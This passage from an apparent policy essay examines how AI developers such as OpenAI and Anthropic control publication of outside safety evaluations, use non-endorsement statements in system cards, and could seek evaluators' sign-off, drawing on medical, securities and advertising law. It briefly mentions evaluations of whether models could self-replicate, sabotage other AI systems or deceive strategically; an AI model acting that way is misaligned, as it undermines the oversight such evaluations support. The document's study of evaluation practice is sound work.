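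METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. According to Reuters, they were worried about future investigations in general, which is a more respectable motive than wanting repeat business but still gave them a reason to go easier on OpenAI.

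Three months after the report, OpenAI chose METR for another assessment, although it acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. This is some reassurance that an evaluator can publish uncomfortable findings and be invited back, but it is a single case, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside its offices, with Accenture's AI business Faculty in the lead. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. An unfavourable report could therefore lose Accenture other business as well as its evaluation fee. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that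 nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

Employees may also feel pressure, and evaluators depend on them for information that tests can't provide. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would limit what evaluators can learn and publish.

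### The promise of editorial independence

Accenture's role at Anthropic is an example of embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside a developer for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026, along with freedom to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

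OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included a condition that there be time to fix any problems found before publication, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays because announcing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. The delay also lets a developer prepare its own account of a problem before the public hears of it.

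The terms the companies sought in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, partly because they feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

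Both companies gave Reuters a milder account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. This gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators least well placed to resist it. Reuters does not say which rule applies to Faculty, and when Anthropic announced the appointment, it had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings.

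OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. As stated, these terms clearly give OpenAI less control than the written-approval terms in the 2025 excerpts.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, made some of the terms public. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors and set out protocols for publication, disputes and conversations with staff. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, differs from the other three because the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

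Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave the fullest account of its own conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and may request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will have access to at least one.

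If the two sides disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings. It is independent of OpenAI's management, according to Transluce, but is part of the wider OpenAI organisation. Transluce does not say whether it could publish a disputed passage if the committee sided with OpenAI.

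Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, negotiated similar rights. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

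Apollo's terms also let it publish important information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has some point, because an evaluator could otherwise spread an employee's mistake under its own name. But it gives OpenAI a say over testimony about itself, and OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if other employees approach the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

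These arrangements differ mainly in who has the last word on the text and in what the evaluator may reveal about the limits.

| Arrangement | Developer's power over publication | What the evaluator may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Supplier excerpts | Written approval before any publication | Nothing without permission, since the terms are confidential |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction requests; no results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
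| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction requests, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation for what employees say | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |
| Anthropic, evaluators it knows | None over conclusions or what to publish, by Anthropic's account | Not covered in Anthropic's reply to Reuters |
| Anthropic, new firms | Comment and approval | Not covered in Anthropic's reply to Reuters |

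The most useful right for evaluators may be the right to describe the limits on what they can say. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Knowing about a redaction makes readers cautious. Otherwise, they will probably take the remaining text as the evaluator's whole opinion.

Evaluators have also tried to agree on conditions so that each one doesn't have to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. More than 200 researchers have signed a separate public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Neither the standard nor the letter binds a developer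 that doesn't agree to it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it hopes its pilots will help establish some.

Critics think the pilots fall well short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged access comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says it does not have this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work itself, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge.

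The new terms are an improvement, but they still let the developer speak publicly first. OpenAI could name its four assessors on November 16 and present the programme as support for its commitments under a voluntary AI safety accord signed at the White House. Transluce's six weeks of work were not due to begin until early December, so its findings were unlikely to appear before mid-January. Transluce did what it could by publishing its terms at the outset and warning that the assessment could not replace other forms of public oversight.

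## Non-endorsement statements and whether readers heed them

A developer that doesn't want to imply endorsement can tell readers that its outside evaluators did not endorse anything. This non-endorsement statement takes one sentence, and the developer can print it without permission. Evaluators also write such statements, as do scientific bodies that send their reports out for review. Some versions are much more useful than others, and research on similar wording in advertising suggests that many readers ignore or misread it.

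### OpenAI's sentence, from GPT-4 to o3

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4, or attack it to find its faults. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, ends by thanking 41 of these experts by name. Just before the names, OpenAI writes that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) repeats the sentence and the names.

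The non-endorsement sentence applies to fewer people than it seems to. In the next paragraph of the card, OpenAI thanks 14 people for "valuable input on drafts" without adding such a sentence, although readers could more easily mistake someone who commented on the document for a supporter of its conclusions. OpenAI also includes no non-endorsement statement in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* when it thanks the legal technology company Casetext and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, for running GPT-4's simulated bar exam.

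The acknowledgements in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card do not mention the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and it is the only outside evaluator that OpenAI names in the card's overview. There, OpenAI reports ARC's evaluation "with the conclusion that" the model probably could not yet do this, which leaves it unclear whether the conclusion was ARC's, OpenAI's or both. The non-endorsement sentence comes 27 pages later and does not cover ARC.

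OpenAI broadened the sentence for o1, a model it released in December 2024. The *o1 System Card* (2024) changed "this red teaming process" to "the testing process", and the names below the sentence now included six organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, as well as 45 individual red teamers.

The sentence then disappeared from the acknowledgements, where readers would expect it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, has acknowledgements with neither the sentence nor a list of outside testers, although an appendix summarises Apollo's results. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published two months later, has no acknowledgements section, although it has a section on assessments by METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs.

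| Model | Non-endorsement sentence in the acknowledgements | Outside red teamers named there | How OpenAI words its conclusion on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Yes | 41 individuals | No overall risk rating |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 45 individuals and six organisations | "we have identified" the models as medium risk, through internal evaluations and work with outside red teamers |
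| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | No | None | "Internal and external evaluations classify" the model as medium risk |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | No such section | None | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "determined" that the models do not reach High |

The implied endorsement grew stronger between o1 and GPT-4.5 because OpenAI stopped telling readers that testers had not endorsed its plans and stopped presenting the risk rating as its own. Medium risk is a category in OpenAI's rulebook, and OpenAI's staff decide each model's category. Outside evaluators may supply evidence for that decision, but a reader who reads that "external evaluations classify" GPT-4.5 as medium risk will reasonably suppose that outsiders chose the rating or agreed with it.

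OpenAI's wording for o3 is much better, even without a non-endorsement statement. OpenAI names the internal group that reached the conclusion, so readers have less reason to attribute it to METR or Apollo. Whether a developer includes such a statement is therefore a poor measure of how carefully it has treated its evaluators. The link to METR's full report in the GPT-5.6 card also helps a curious reader more than a line in the acknowledgements would.

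### What "deployment plans" leaves out

OpenAI's sentence mentions "deployment plans", which covers the decision to release, and "policies", which is vague. It does not mention the conclusion on risk.

The omission matters in the o1 card. On the page before the acknowledgements, OpenAI writes that it identified the models as medium risk partly through "collaborations with external red teamers". In the acknowledgements, it thanks the testers for having "informed our risk assessments", then says that they did not endorse its deployment plans. In Grice's terms, OpenAI has cancelled the implicature that the testers endorsed deployment, but a careful reader could still conclude that METR and Apollo agreed with the medium rating and took no position on the launch.

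The case of Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher, shows how the risk conclusion can become associated with a particular expert. He is one of the 41 people named below the non-endorsement statement for GPT-4, and OpenAI lists him again in the o1 card as a collaborator on its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, about a tool that searches the web and writes reports, names him in the main text as an MIT fellow who wrote two sets of test questions. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other has 87 that call for expert or unwritten knowledge. The tool scored 74% on the second, harder set.

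In the same section, OpenAI says it believes the tool "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that the assessment is limited because it used no classified information. This is a good caveat, but it concerns the evidence, and OpenAI does not say what Hecla thought of the result. An exam-setter may have a firm opinion on what score would be worrying, or may think that no multiple-choice exam could show whether the tool is dangerous. Because MIT's name appears beside OpenAI's conclusion, readers are likely to assume that Hecla found the score reassuring.

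OpenAI does better with its biology experts in the same card. It reports that, "based on the evaluations presented and their limited use of the model", the experts thought the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. The experts are anonymous, and "fully" leaves open how much partial help they thought the model could give. But readers still learn what the experts concluded and how limited their evidence was, which is more useful than learning that the experts did not endorse OpenAI's policies.

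### Statements by evaluators and reviewers

The US and UK governments each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models, and the two institutes tested o1 together before its release. In a section headed "Disclaimer" on the first page of their report's main text, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that nobody should take their results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

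The institutes also give reasons. They measured capabilities in three fields (biology, hacking, and software and AI development), but judging how large or likely a risk is would require other information. Their methods were still changing. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. It also had trouble using software tools, so the institutes adapted their set-up to compensate. They warn that a version better suited to those tools might do better, and they make no claims about other versions.

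This statement is stronger than OpenAI's because the evaluators wrote it, put it before their results and explained why those results could not support a verdict. It also means that neither OpenAI nor its critics could cite the report as proof that o1 was safe or dangerous.

The US institute gave the models 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The UK institute used 47 challenges, which experts had sorted by difficulty, and also counted results over ten attempts. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%. A developer could truthfully report either that government testers found o1 ahead of other models at hacking or that they found it behind. Readers of the joint report can see both results,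 along with the warning about what they can't conclude from either.

The same report also has a more familiar disclaimer, in which the institutes write that naming a commercial product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement" by the US standards agency NIST or the UK science ministry. This protects the two governments, but it would fit almost any report that mentions a product, and readers learn nothing about o1 from it.

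The institutes put their caution in their own report, so a developer that summarises the results elsewhere can leave it out, as OpenAI did with METR's warning about the GPT-5.6 evaluation.

The review process at the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, is a closer parallel to methodology review. The Academies send draft reports to outside experts and print the experts' names near the front of the published version. A standard note there says that the reviewers "were not asked to endorse the conclusions or recommendations" and did not see the final draft before its release. It also says that the committee that wrote the report and the institution are responsible for the content.

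This note is persuasive because the Academies tell readers that the reviewers never saw the final draft. That fact shows why it is unsafe to assume the reviewers endorsed the text, which the words "not an endorsement" alone don't explain. OpenAI could have given readers a similar fact about gpt-oss by disclosing that the reviewers' draft contained results from a different model.

The Academies' note removes a false reason for confidence in the report. But the Academies keep the reviewers' comments confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a reviewer admired the report or thought its main recommendation was a mistake.

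### From a vague statement to a specific one

OpenAI's sentence would have been true whether all 41 red teamers had approved of the launch or all had opposed it. Readers can rightly conclude from it that participation doesn't imply support, but they can't learn from it whether anyone objected.

Some of the GPT-4 testers had reservations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes ARC as calling its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". It also quotes Aviv Ovadya, one of the 41, who said the experience had taught him that "red teaming alone is not enough". He wanted companies to also support tools that use the same AI system to defend the institutions it might harm. Neither quotation shows that ARC or Ovadya opposed the release, but both are about whether the testing was adequate, which OpenAI's sentence does not address.

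OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that the red teaming was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also wrote that it was looking for clearer terms than "red team", partly "to avoid false assurances". The company evidently understood the danger, but it did not connect these general cautions to what particular testers thought.

Calder Bio, the invented laboratory with the 40 virology problems, shows what a more specific statement would look like. Using OpenAI's formula, the developer that hired Calder might add at the end of its card:

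> Participation in testing is not an endorsement of our deployment plans or policies.

Immediately after the conclusion on biological risk, it could instead write:

> Calder Bio wrote the 40 problems and agrees with the score. It told us that 40 problems are too few to support any conclusion about biological risk. The conclusion above is ours alone. We did not ask Calder whether we should release the model.

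Each of the four sentences in the second version corrects a particular mistake. A reader learns that Calder stands by the number, that it has a serious doubt about the method, who reached the conclusion on risk, and that Calder gave no opinion on the release only because nobody asked for one. If Calder changed its mind, the developer would have to revise the second version but not the first.

A correction's position matters as well as its content. A reader who meets OpenAI's conclusion on one page and the correction 27 pages later has to remember the conclusion, notice that the correction applies to it, and revise a belief that may already be firm. Many people will never reach the acknowledgements, and those who do may assume they contain only thanks.

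Printing the evaluator's own words in the card would be better still. Apollo's appendix to the OpenAI card for o3 comes close. After a short introduction, the text switches to a "we" that is apparently Apollo, as in the explanation that "our strategic deception evaluations" are still private. According to the appendix, the sabotage tests measured whether a model could sabotage another AI system when told to, not whether it was inclined to. Some tests had only a single attempt and others produced no results for o3, so the scores are a lower bound. The appendix has no non-endorsement statement, but anyone who reads it through will find it difficult to claim that Apollo declared o3 safe.

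### Experiments on disclaimers

Advertising researchers have studied the same basic problem, in which people infer approval from a name or credential and then read a sentence meant to correct them. In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2012) found 18 experiments on messages that governments require advertisers to include. The messages increased confusion in all 18, and in the 15 that measured people's perceptions, attitudes or decisions, they either had no benefit or did harm.

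Green and Armstrong then ran their own experiment for a Florida court case. They showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had a credential in implant dentistry. The state required a disclaimer on advertisements that mentioned the credential. People who saw the disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credential, and they drew false and damaging conclusions about the one who had it.

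The disclaimer in the dentist study did have an effect, but in the wrong direction. A reader of a system card might similarly take "not an endorsement" as an indirect admission that the testers objected, which would be unfair to a developer whose testers were content. A specific statement carries less of this risk because it leaves readers less to guess. The study calls for some caution because it originated in a legal dispute, and the 18 earlier experiments covered many kinds of required message, not only those about approval.

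Trademark disputes deal more directly with borrowed reputation. In 1987 a US appeals court considered advertisements in which the cable channel Showtime used the name of its rival HBO. The court cited research suggesting that disclaimers are generally ineffective, especially when they depend on brief words such as "no" or "not". It put the burden on Showtime to produce evidence that any disclaimer it proposed would significantly reduce confusion. OpenAI's sentence depends on a single "not", and OpenAI has published no evidence that readers notice it.

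Dietary supplements provide an example from outside the courts. American manufacturers that make certain health claims on a label must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research on these labels in 2015 and concluded in their article's title that the disclaimers "do not reliably communicate the intended issues".

None of these studies tested readers of system cards. Policy staff and AI researchers read more carefully than someone choosing a dentist, and many of them already know that red teamers don't approve releases. Journalists on a deadline may be more like the shoppers. Advertisers also usually put a disclaimer in the advertisement or on the package, where it is more likely to be seen than a sentence at the back of a long technical document. The research gives good reason to doubt that OpenAI's sentence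 has much effect on ordinary readers, but it can't show how large that effect is. A developer could measure it cheaply by showing people the same summary with no statement, a blanket statement or a specific one, and asking what they think the evaluator concluded.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reports early studies suggesting that the model's cautious phrasing could make users trust it too much, because they took the caution as a sign of reliability. It adds that people might pay less attention to such hedges over time. OpenAI applied these observations only to the model's answers, but a careful-sounding line in a system card could plausibly affect readers in the same way.

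### Borrowed names and reluctant volunteers

Critics can argue that blanket statements mainly protect the developer, who benefits from the evaluators' reputations while disclaiming their endorsement. The o1 card lists METR, Apollo and four other organisations, and their names make the testing look serious. The sentence above the list has almost no downside for OpenAI, since it neither reduces the list's prestige nor reveals any criticism. If anyone later complains that OpenAI used METR's reputation to sell a launch, the company can point to the acknowledgements.

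A non-endorsement statement can be useful to outside evaluators even if no ordinary reader sees it. A university researcher may be willing to spend a few days looking for faults in a model but unwilling to appear to support the company that sells it. Without some public assurance, the researcher might refuse to take part, and the developer would lose a chance to find a dangerous fault. The statement gives the researcher something to show an employer, a colleague or a reporter. It also makes public criticism less awkward. When Ovadya said that red teaming was not enough, nobody could fairly accuse him of going back on an endorsement.

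OpenAI has published nothing on whether testers asked for the non-endorsement statement or would have refused without it. One or the other seems likely, particularly for people who test a model as individuals and have no organisation to publish a statement for them.

But the reply supports having some statement, and a specific one would protect the volunteer at least as well. Developers could also let testers decide whether to be named, much as some journals ask for consent before an author thanks anyone in print. The main obstacle is that specific statements take more work and can be embarrassing. OpenAI would have had to ask each of its 41 red teamers what they thought, or at least separate those it had asked about risk from those it hadn't. It might then have had to print that some disagreed.

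For a large panel, a blanket non-endorsement statement may be the only practical option, and it is adequate if it covers the conclusion on risk and appears beside it. Impracticality is a much weaker excuse when a developer relies on one or two named organisations. OpenAI could have asked ARC in one email whether it agreed with the sentence about GPT-4 in the overview, and printed the answer there.

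## Letting evaluators check and approve the summary

Before publishing a summary, a developer can ask the outside evaluator whether it is right. If the evaluator approves it and the developer records the approval, the summary has an author sign-off. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary a day after publishing it. The case shows what such a check could catch and what it would still miss.

### The Eleos correction

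Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, having decided not to release the model generally, largely because of its hacking skills. One chapter covers the model's welfare, meaning whether it has experiences or interests that matter morally. The chapter includes Anthropic's own tests and an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies sentience and well-being in AI systems. Eleos had done similar work on Claude 4 a year earlier. According to NYU (2025), which hosted a discussion of that work, Anthropic and Eleos both stressed that nobody should take the evidence at face value.

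On April 8 Anthropic published a corrected card. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the passages about Eleos in sections 5.1.2 and 5.9 to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Section 5.1.2 is Anthropic's list of key findings, three sentences of which are about Eleos. Section 5.9 gives Eleos's findings at greater length and in Eleos's own voice ("We conducted 259 manual interviews").

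Anthropic did not print the old wording in the changelog, but an unofficial wiki about the card paraphrases section 5.9 on its page *Eleos AI Research*. The paraphrase is probably based on the first version of the card, because another page of the wiki, *Section 5*, gives page numbers one lower than those in the corrected card, and the changelog added one page.

| Topic | Wiki paraphrase, probably of the first version | Corrected section 5.9, in Eleos's voice | Corrected section 5.1.2, in Anthropic's voice |
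|---|---|---|---|
| How easily an interviewer can sway the model | Much less easily than Opus 4 | Much less easily than Opus 4 | Less easily than "past models" |
| Calm about its own nature | Yes, "unlike Opus 4" | Yes, with no comparison | Yes, with no comparison |
| Whether it is conscious | Professes uncertainty | Professes uncertainty, but usually gives a qualified "yes" if pressed | Hedges extensively about its experience |
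| Whether its stated preferences predict its choices of task | Only weakly | Only weakly, among harmless tasks | Not mentioned |

The most informative difference is the phrase "unlike Opus 4" in the second row. People who condense a text often omit things but rarely add comparisons, so the first version probably contained this one and Anthropic probably removed it. The qualified "yes" is weaker evidence, because it could be new in the corrected version or the wiki's author could have dropped it. Settling either point would require comparing the two versions of the card.

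If Anthropic did remove the comparison, the change was small but not trivial. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview is "probably the most psychologically settled model we have trained to date", and an outside finding that the model was calm where an earlier one had not been would support that conclusion. For a day, Anthropic would have credited Eleos with a favourable comparison that was missing from the latest version of Eleos's report.

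None of this shows that Eleos objected. Eleos may have revised its report late, or Anthropic may have copied from an old draft, and either could have noticed the mismatch. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, a recruitment page for Eleos's research programme, invites applicants to build on "our evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview" and does not mention a correction. That would fit a mix-up between versions, although few organisations would complain on a recruitment page.

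Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the card within a day and recording the change publicly. But a correction doesn't reach every copy, and the wiki page still has the comparison with Opus 4. The corrected card may not be final, since another unofficial page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists further corrections on April 14.

### What the corrected summary still leaves out

The corrected version of section 5.1.2 still differs from the findings that appear under Eleos's name 33 pages later. Eleos compared the model's suggestibility with that of Opus 4, and Anthropic turned this into a comparison with "past models". The broader claim may still be true, because Anthropic's own interviews suggest that newer models are generally harder to sway.

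Anthropic also writes that Eleos's assessment "(in our view) largely corroborates" its own findings. The words in brackets are useful because they mark this as Anthropic's judgement, which Eleos may not share. The word "largely" covers at least one notable exception. Anthropic found that the model's reports about itself "tend to correlate well with behavior", and that the model stands out for preferring complex tasks. Eleos found that, among harmless tasks, the model's reports only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to say it preferred complex tasks, but it did not choose them over simple ones.

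Both organisations could be right. Eleos tested two intermediate versions of the model, whereas Anthropic used the final version unless it stated otherwise. Anthropic also took the model's answers at face value when it assessed task preferences, while Eleos compared them with what the model did. But a reader who sees only the key findings will not know that the two organisations' results seem to conflict.

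Anthropic was less careful in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1. After rating the risk from automated AI research as low, it writes that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment", without adding "in our view". "Consistent with" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Calder Bio, the invented laboratory whose test model solved 6 of 40 virology problems, could call its result consistent with either low or moderate risk, because 40 problems are too few to tell them apart.

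### Four levels of sign-off

A developer could ask an evaluator for anything from a quick check of the numbers to permission to use its name. The times below are rough estimates for a passage of a few paragraphs.

| Level | Question for the evaluator | Error it catches | Time before a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Are the figures, names, versions and attributions right? | Misreported results, outdated drafts, missing credit | A few hours |
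| Approving the summary | Does the passage give a fair picture of your work? | Missing caveats, selective emphasis, claims broader than the finding | One to three days, including a round of edits |
| Adding a dissent | What do you disagree with, in your own words? | A disagreement that editing can't remove | Several days, or longer if confidential material is involved |
| Withdrawing one's name | Do you still want us to name you? | Use of the evaluator's reputation for a passage it rejects | Minutes to decide, but perhaps a day to rewrite the passage |

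**Checking facts** is the easiest level and would catch a surprising number of mistakes. The three sentences on Eleos in section 5.1.2 come to about 75 words. Someone at Eleos could have compared them with the latest report in minutes, and could also have queried "past models". The same check would help with credit. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the biology evaluations. CAIS would probably have spotted the omission if it had seen the section first.

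A check before launch can't catch changes the evaluator makes to its report after the check. If Eleos revised its report after Anthropic had finalised the card, a card that was accurate when Eleos checked it would be out of date by the time the public read it. To prevent this, the developer has to record which version of the report the evaluator used, and the evaluator has to tell the developer about later changes.

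Checking facts also does little to prevent implied endorsement. If a passage gives Calder's score and then the developer's conclusion, readers might think Calder shares that conclusion, even though Calder would find no factual error in the passage.

**Approving the summary** gives Calder a chance to correct that impression, for example by asking the developer to add Calder's warning that 40 problems are too few. But Calder needs to see the surrounding text to judge the passage properly. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI put its own later tests under a heading about external experts, and SecureBio could not have noticed this from an email containing only the sentences about its work. The developer should send the whole section, with its heading and the conclusion next to it. This is harder to schedule than a fact check because developers often rewrite their conclusions until shortly before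 a launch.

The Mythos Preview card contains a second outside assessment for which this level would have been especially useful. A clinical psychiatrist, whom Anthropic does not name in that section, spent about 20 hours talking with an early version of the model and devised 475 prompts to test how it handles emotional pressure. Anthropic describes this work in its own voice and ends with predictions about what "we might expect" in real-world use, for instance that the model will probably suppress distress to perform. Readers can't tell whether the predictions are the psychiatrist's, Anthropic's or a joint view. An evaluator's approval of the summary matters more when the evaluator says less in its own words. Eleos at least appears in the first person, so readers know whose findings they are reading.

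**Adding a dissent** is for disagreements that remain after the two sides have edited the text. Calder might accept that the passage reports its work fairly but think the developer's conclusion doesn't follow, and rewording the passage wouldn't resolve that. A dissent takes longer because the developer will want to read it and probably reply. If the evaluator wants to cite evidence that its contract keeps confidential, it also needs the developer's permission through publication review.

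**Withdrawing one's name** is a last resort. It stops the developer from using Calder's reputation, but it leaves the summary uncorrected and keeps readers from learning who did the work. It also gives a developer with an unwelcome result an incentive to write a summary that no evaluator would accept, wait for the evaluator to withdraw, and then leave out the evaluation altogether. The developer could remove this incentive by committing in advance to disclose that the evaluation took place and that the evaluator declined to be associated with the summary.

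Anonymity doesn't fully solve the problem of borrowed reputation either. Anthropic didn't name the psychiatrist, which keeps that person from being associated with its conclusions, but using the title "clinical psychiatrist" still adds the profession's authority to the finding that the model has a "relatively healthy" personality.

For most evaluations, a developer could ask the evaluator to approve the summary, which includes checking the facts, and offer the two stronger options only if they can't agree. A useful record of the approval would identify the text the evaluator saw, the version of the report it used and any changes it requested, which a one-word reply of "fine" to an unlabelled draft would not do.

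### Permission to thank someone in a medical journal

Other fields have older rules on using an expert's name. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, warns that thanking people in a paper's acknowledgements "may imply endorsement" of the study's data and conclusions. It therefore advises editors to require the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, to get written permission from everyone acknowledged.

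Under the ICMJE's recommendations, an author who wants to thank someone who helped with a study but did too little to count as an author should get that person's written permission. The ICMJE also recommends specifying what each person did, such as collecting data or critically reviewing the study proposal. It imposes no penalty, but a journal that has adopted the advice can delay or refuse a paper until the author complies.

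The ICMJE's advice does not apply to system cards, because developers publish them without a journal editor. It would apply only if the developer submitted the same work to a journal that follows the recommendations. OpenAI or Anthropic could still adopt the practice voluntarily, with little effort. OpenAI would have needed 41 short emails of consent to cover the acknowledgements in the GPT-4 card.

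The protection is limited because the ICMJE asks for permission to print a name, not for approval of the paper. Someone can give that permission without reading the conclusions. Permission could even strengthen the implied endorsement, because a reader who knows the rule may assume that anyone who disagreed would have refused. The rule also doesn't cover unnamed people, so it wouldn't require Anthropic to get anyone's permission before writing in the Mythos Preview card that it is "very grateful to the external testers".

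### Consent to quote an expert in a securities filing

American securities law goes further and requires consent. A company that wants to sell shares to the public generally has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business and the risks to investors. If the company names an accountant, engineer, appraiser or similar professional as having prepared part of the statement or a report used with it, section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires the company to file that person's written consent as well. The SEC can waive the consent if the expert did not prepare the report for the registration and getting consent would be impracticable or cause undue hardship.

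The SEC's Rule 436 requires a company to file an expert's written consent if any part of the expert's report or opinion is "quoted or summarized as such" in the company's registration statement or prospectus. The consent must expressly cover the quotation or summary. The rule also requires consent from experts when the company says that they have reviewed information and that it relies on their authority.

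A missing consent can stop the sale, because section 8 of the Act lets the SEC refuse to let an incomplete registration statement take effect until the company amends it. Under section 11, investors can sue an expert who consented if the part attributed to that expert is materially false or misleading. One defence is that the company did not fairly represent what the expert had said. This liability gives experts a strong reason to read the summary before signing.

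SEC staff published an interpretation in November 2008 that bears closely on implied endorsement. They said a company doesn't have to mention an outside expert just because it relied on one. It needs the expert's consent if it includes or summarises the expert's report and attributes it to the expert. It doesn't need consent for figures it presents as its own if it says only that it considered an outside report. When it mentions the expert, it should make clear which statements are the expert's and which are its own. This is the staff's reading of the law, not a court ruling.

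Neither section 7 nor Rule 436 mentions AI evaluations, and a system card is neither a registration statement nor a prospectus, so on its plain wording the rule does not cover a system card on a developer's website. What follows is inference. If a developer registered shares for sale and summarised METR's findings in the registration statement under METR's name, it might need METR's consent. That would depend partly on whether evaluating AI models counts as a profession that, in the Act's words, "gives authority" to a statement. Copying the system card into the filing could raise the same question. An investor probably could not use the rule to challenge a card that the developer had kept out of its filings.

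The staff's distinction would be useful even where the law doesn't apply. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4.5 card that "internal and external evaluations classify" the model as medium risk. If it followed the 2008 interpretation, OpenAI would have to either say that the rating was its own or get the outside evaluators' consent to attribute it to them.

### Rewording an endorser's opinion in an advertisement

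The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Its guides on endorsements (Part 255 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations) restrict how an advertiser can use an endorser's opinion, but they do not generally require the endorser to approve the text.

An endorsement here is an advertising, marketing or promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or findings of someone other than the advertiser. An organisation's name or seal can be enough. Because this definition depends on what the audience believes, an advertiser can create an endorsement without writing "X endorses our product". The definition is therefore closer to implied endorsement than the ICMJE's advice or Rule 436 is.

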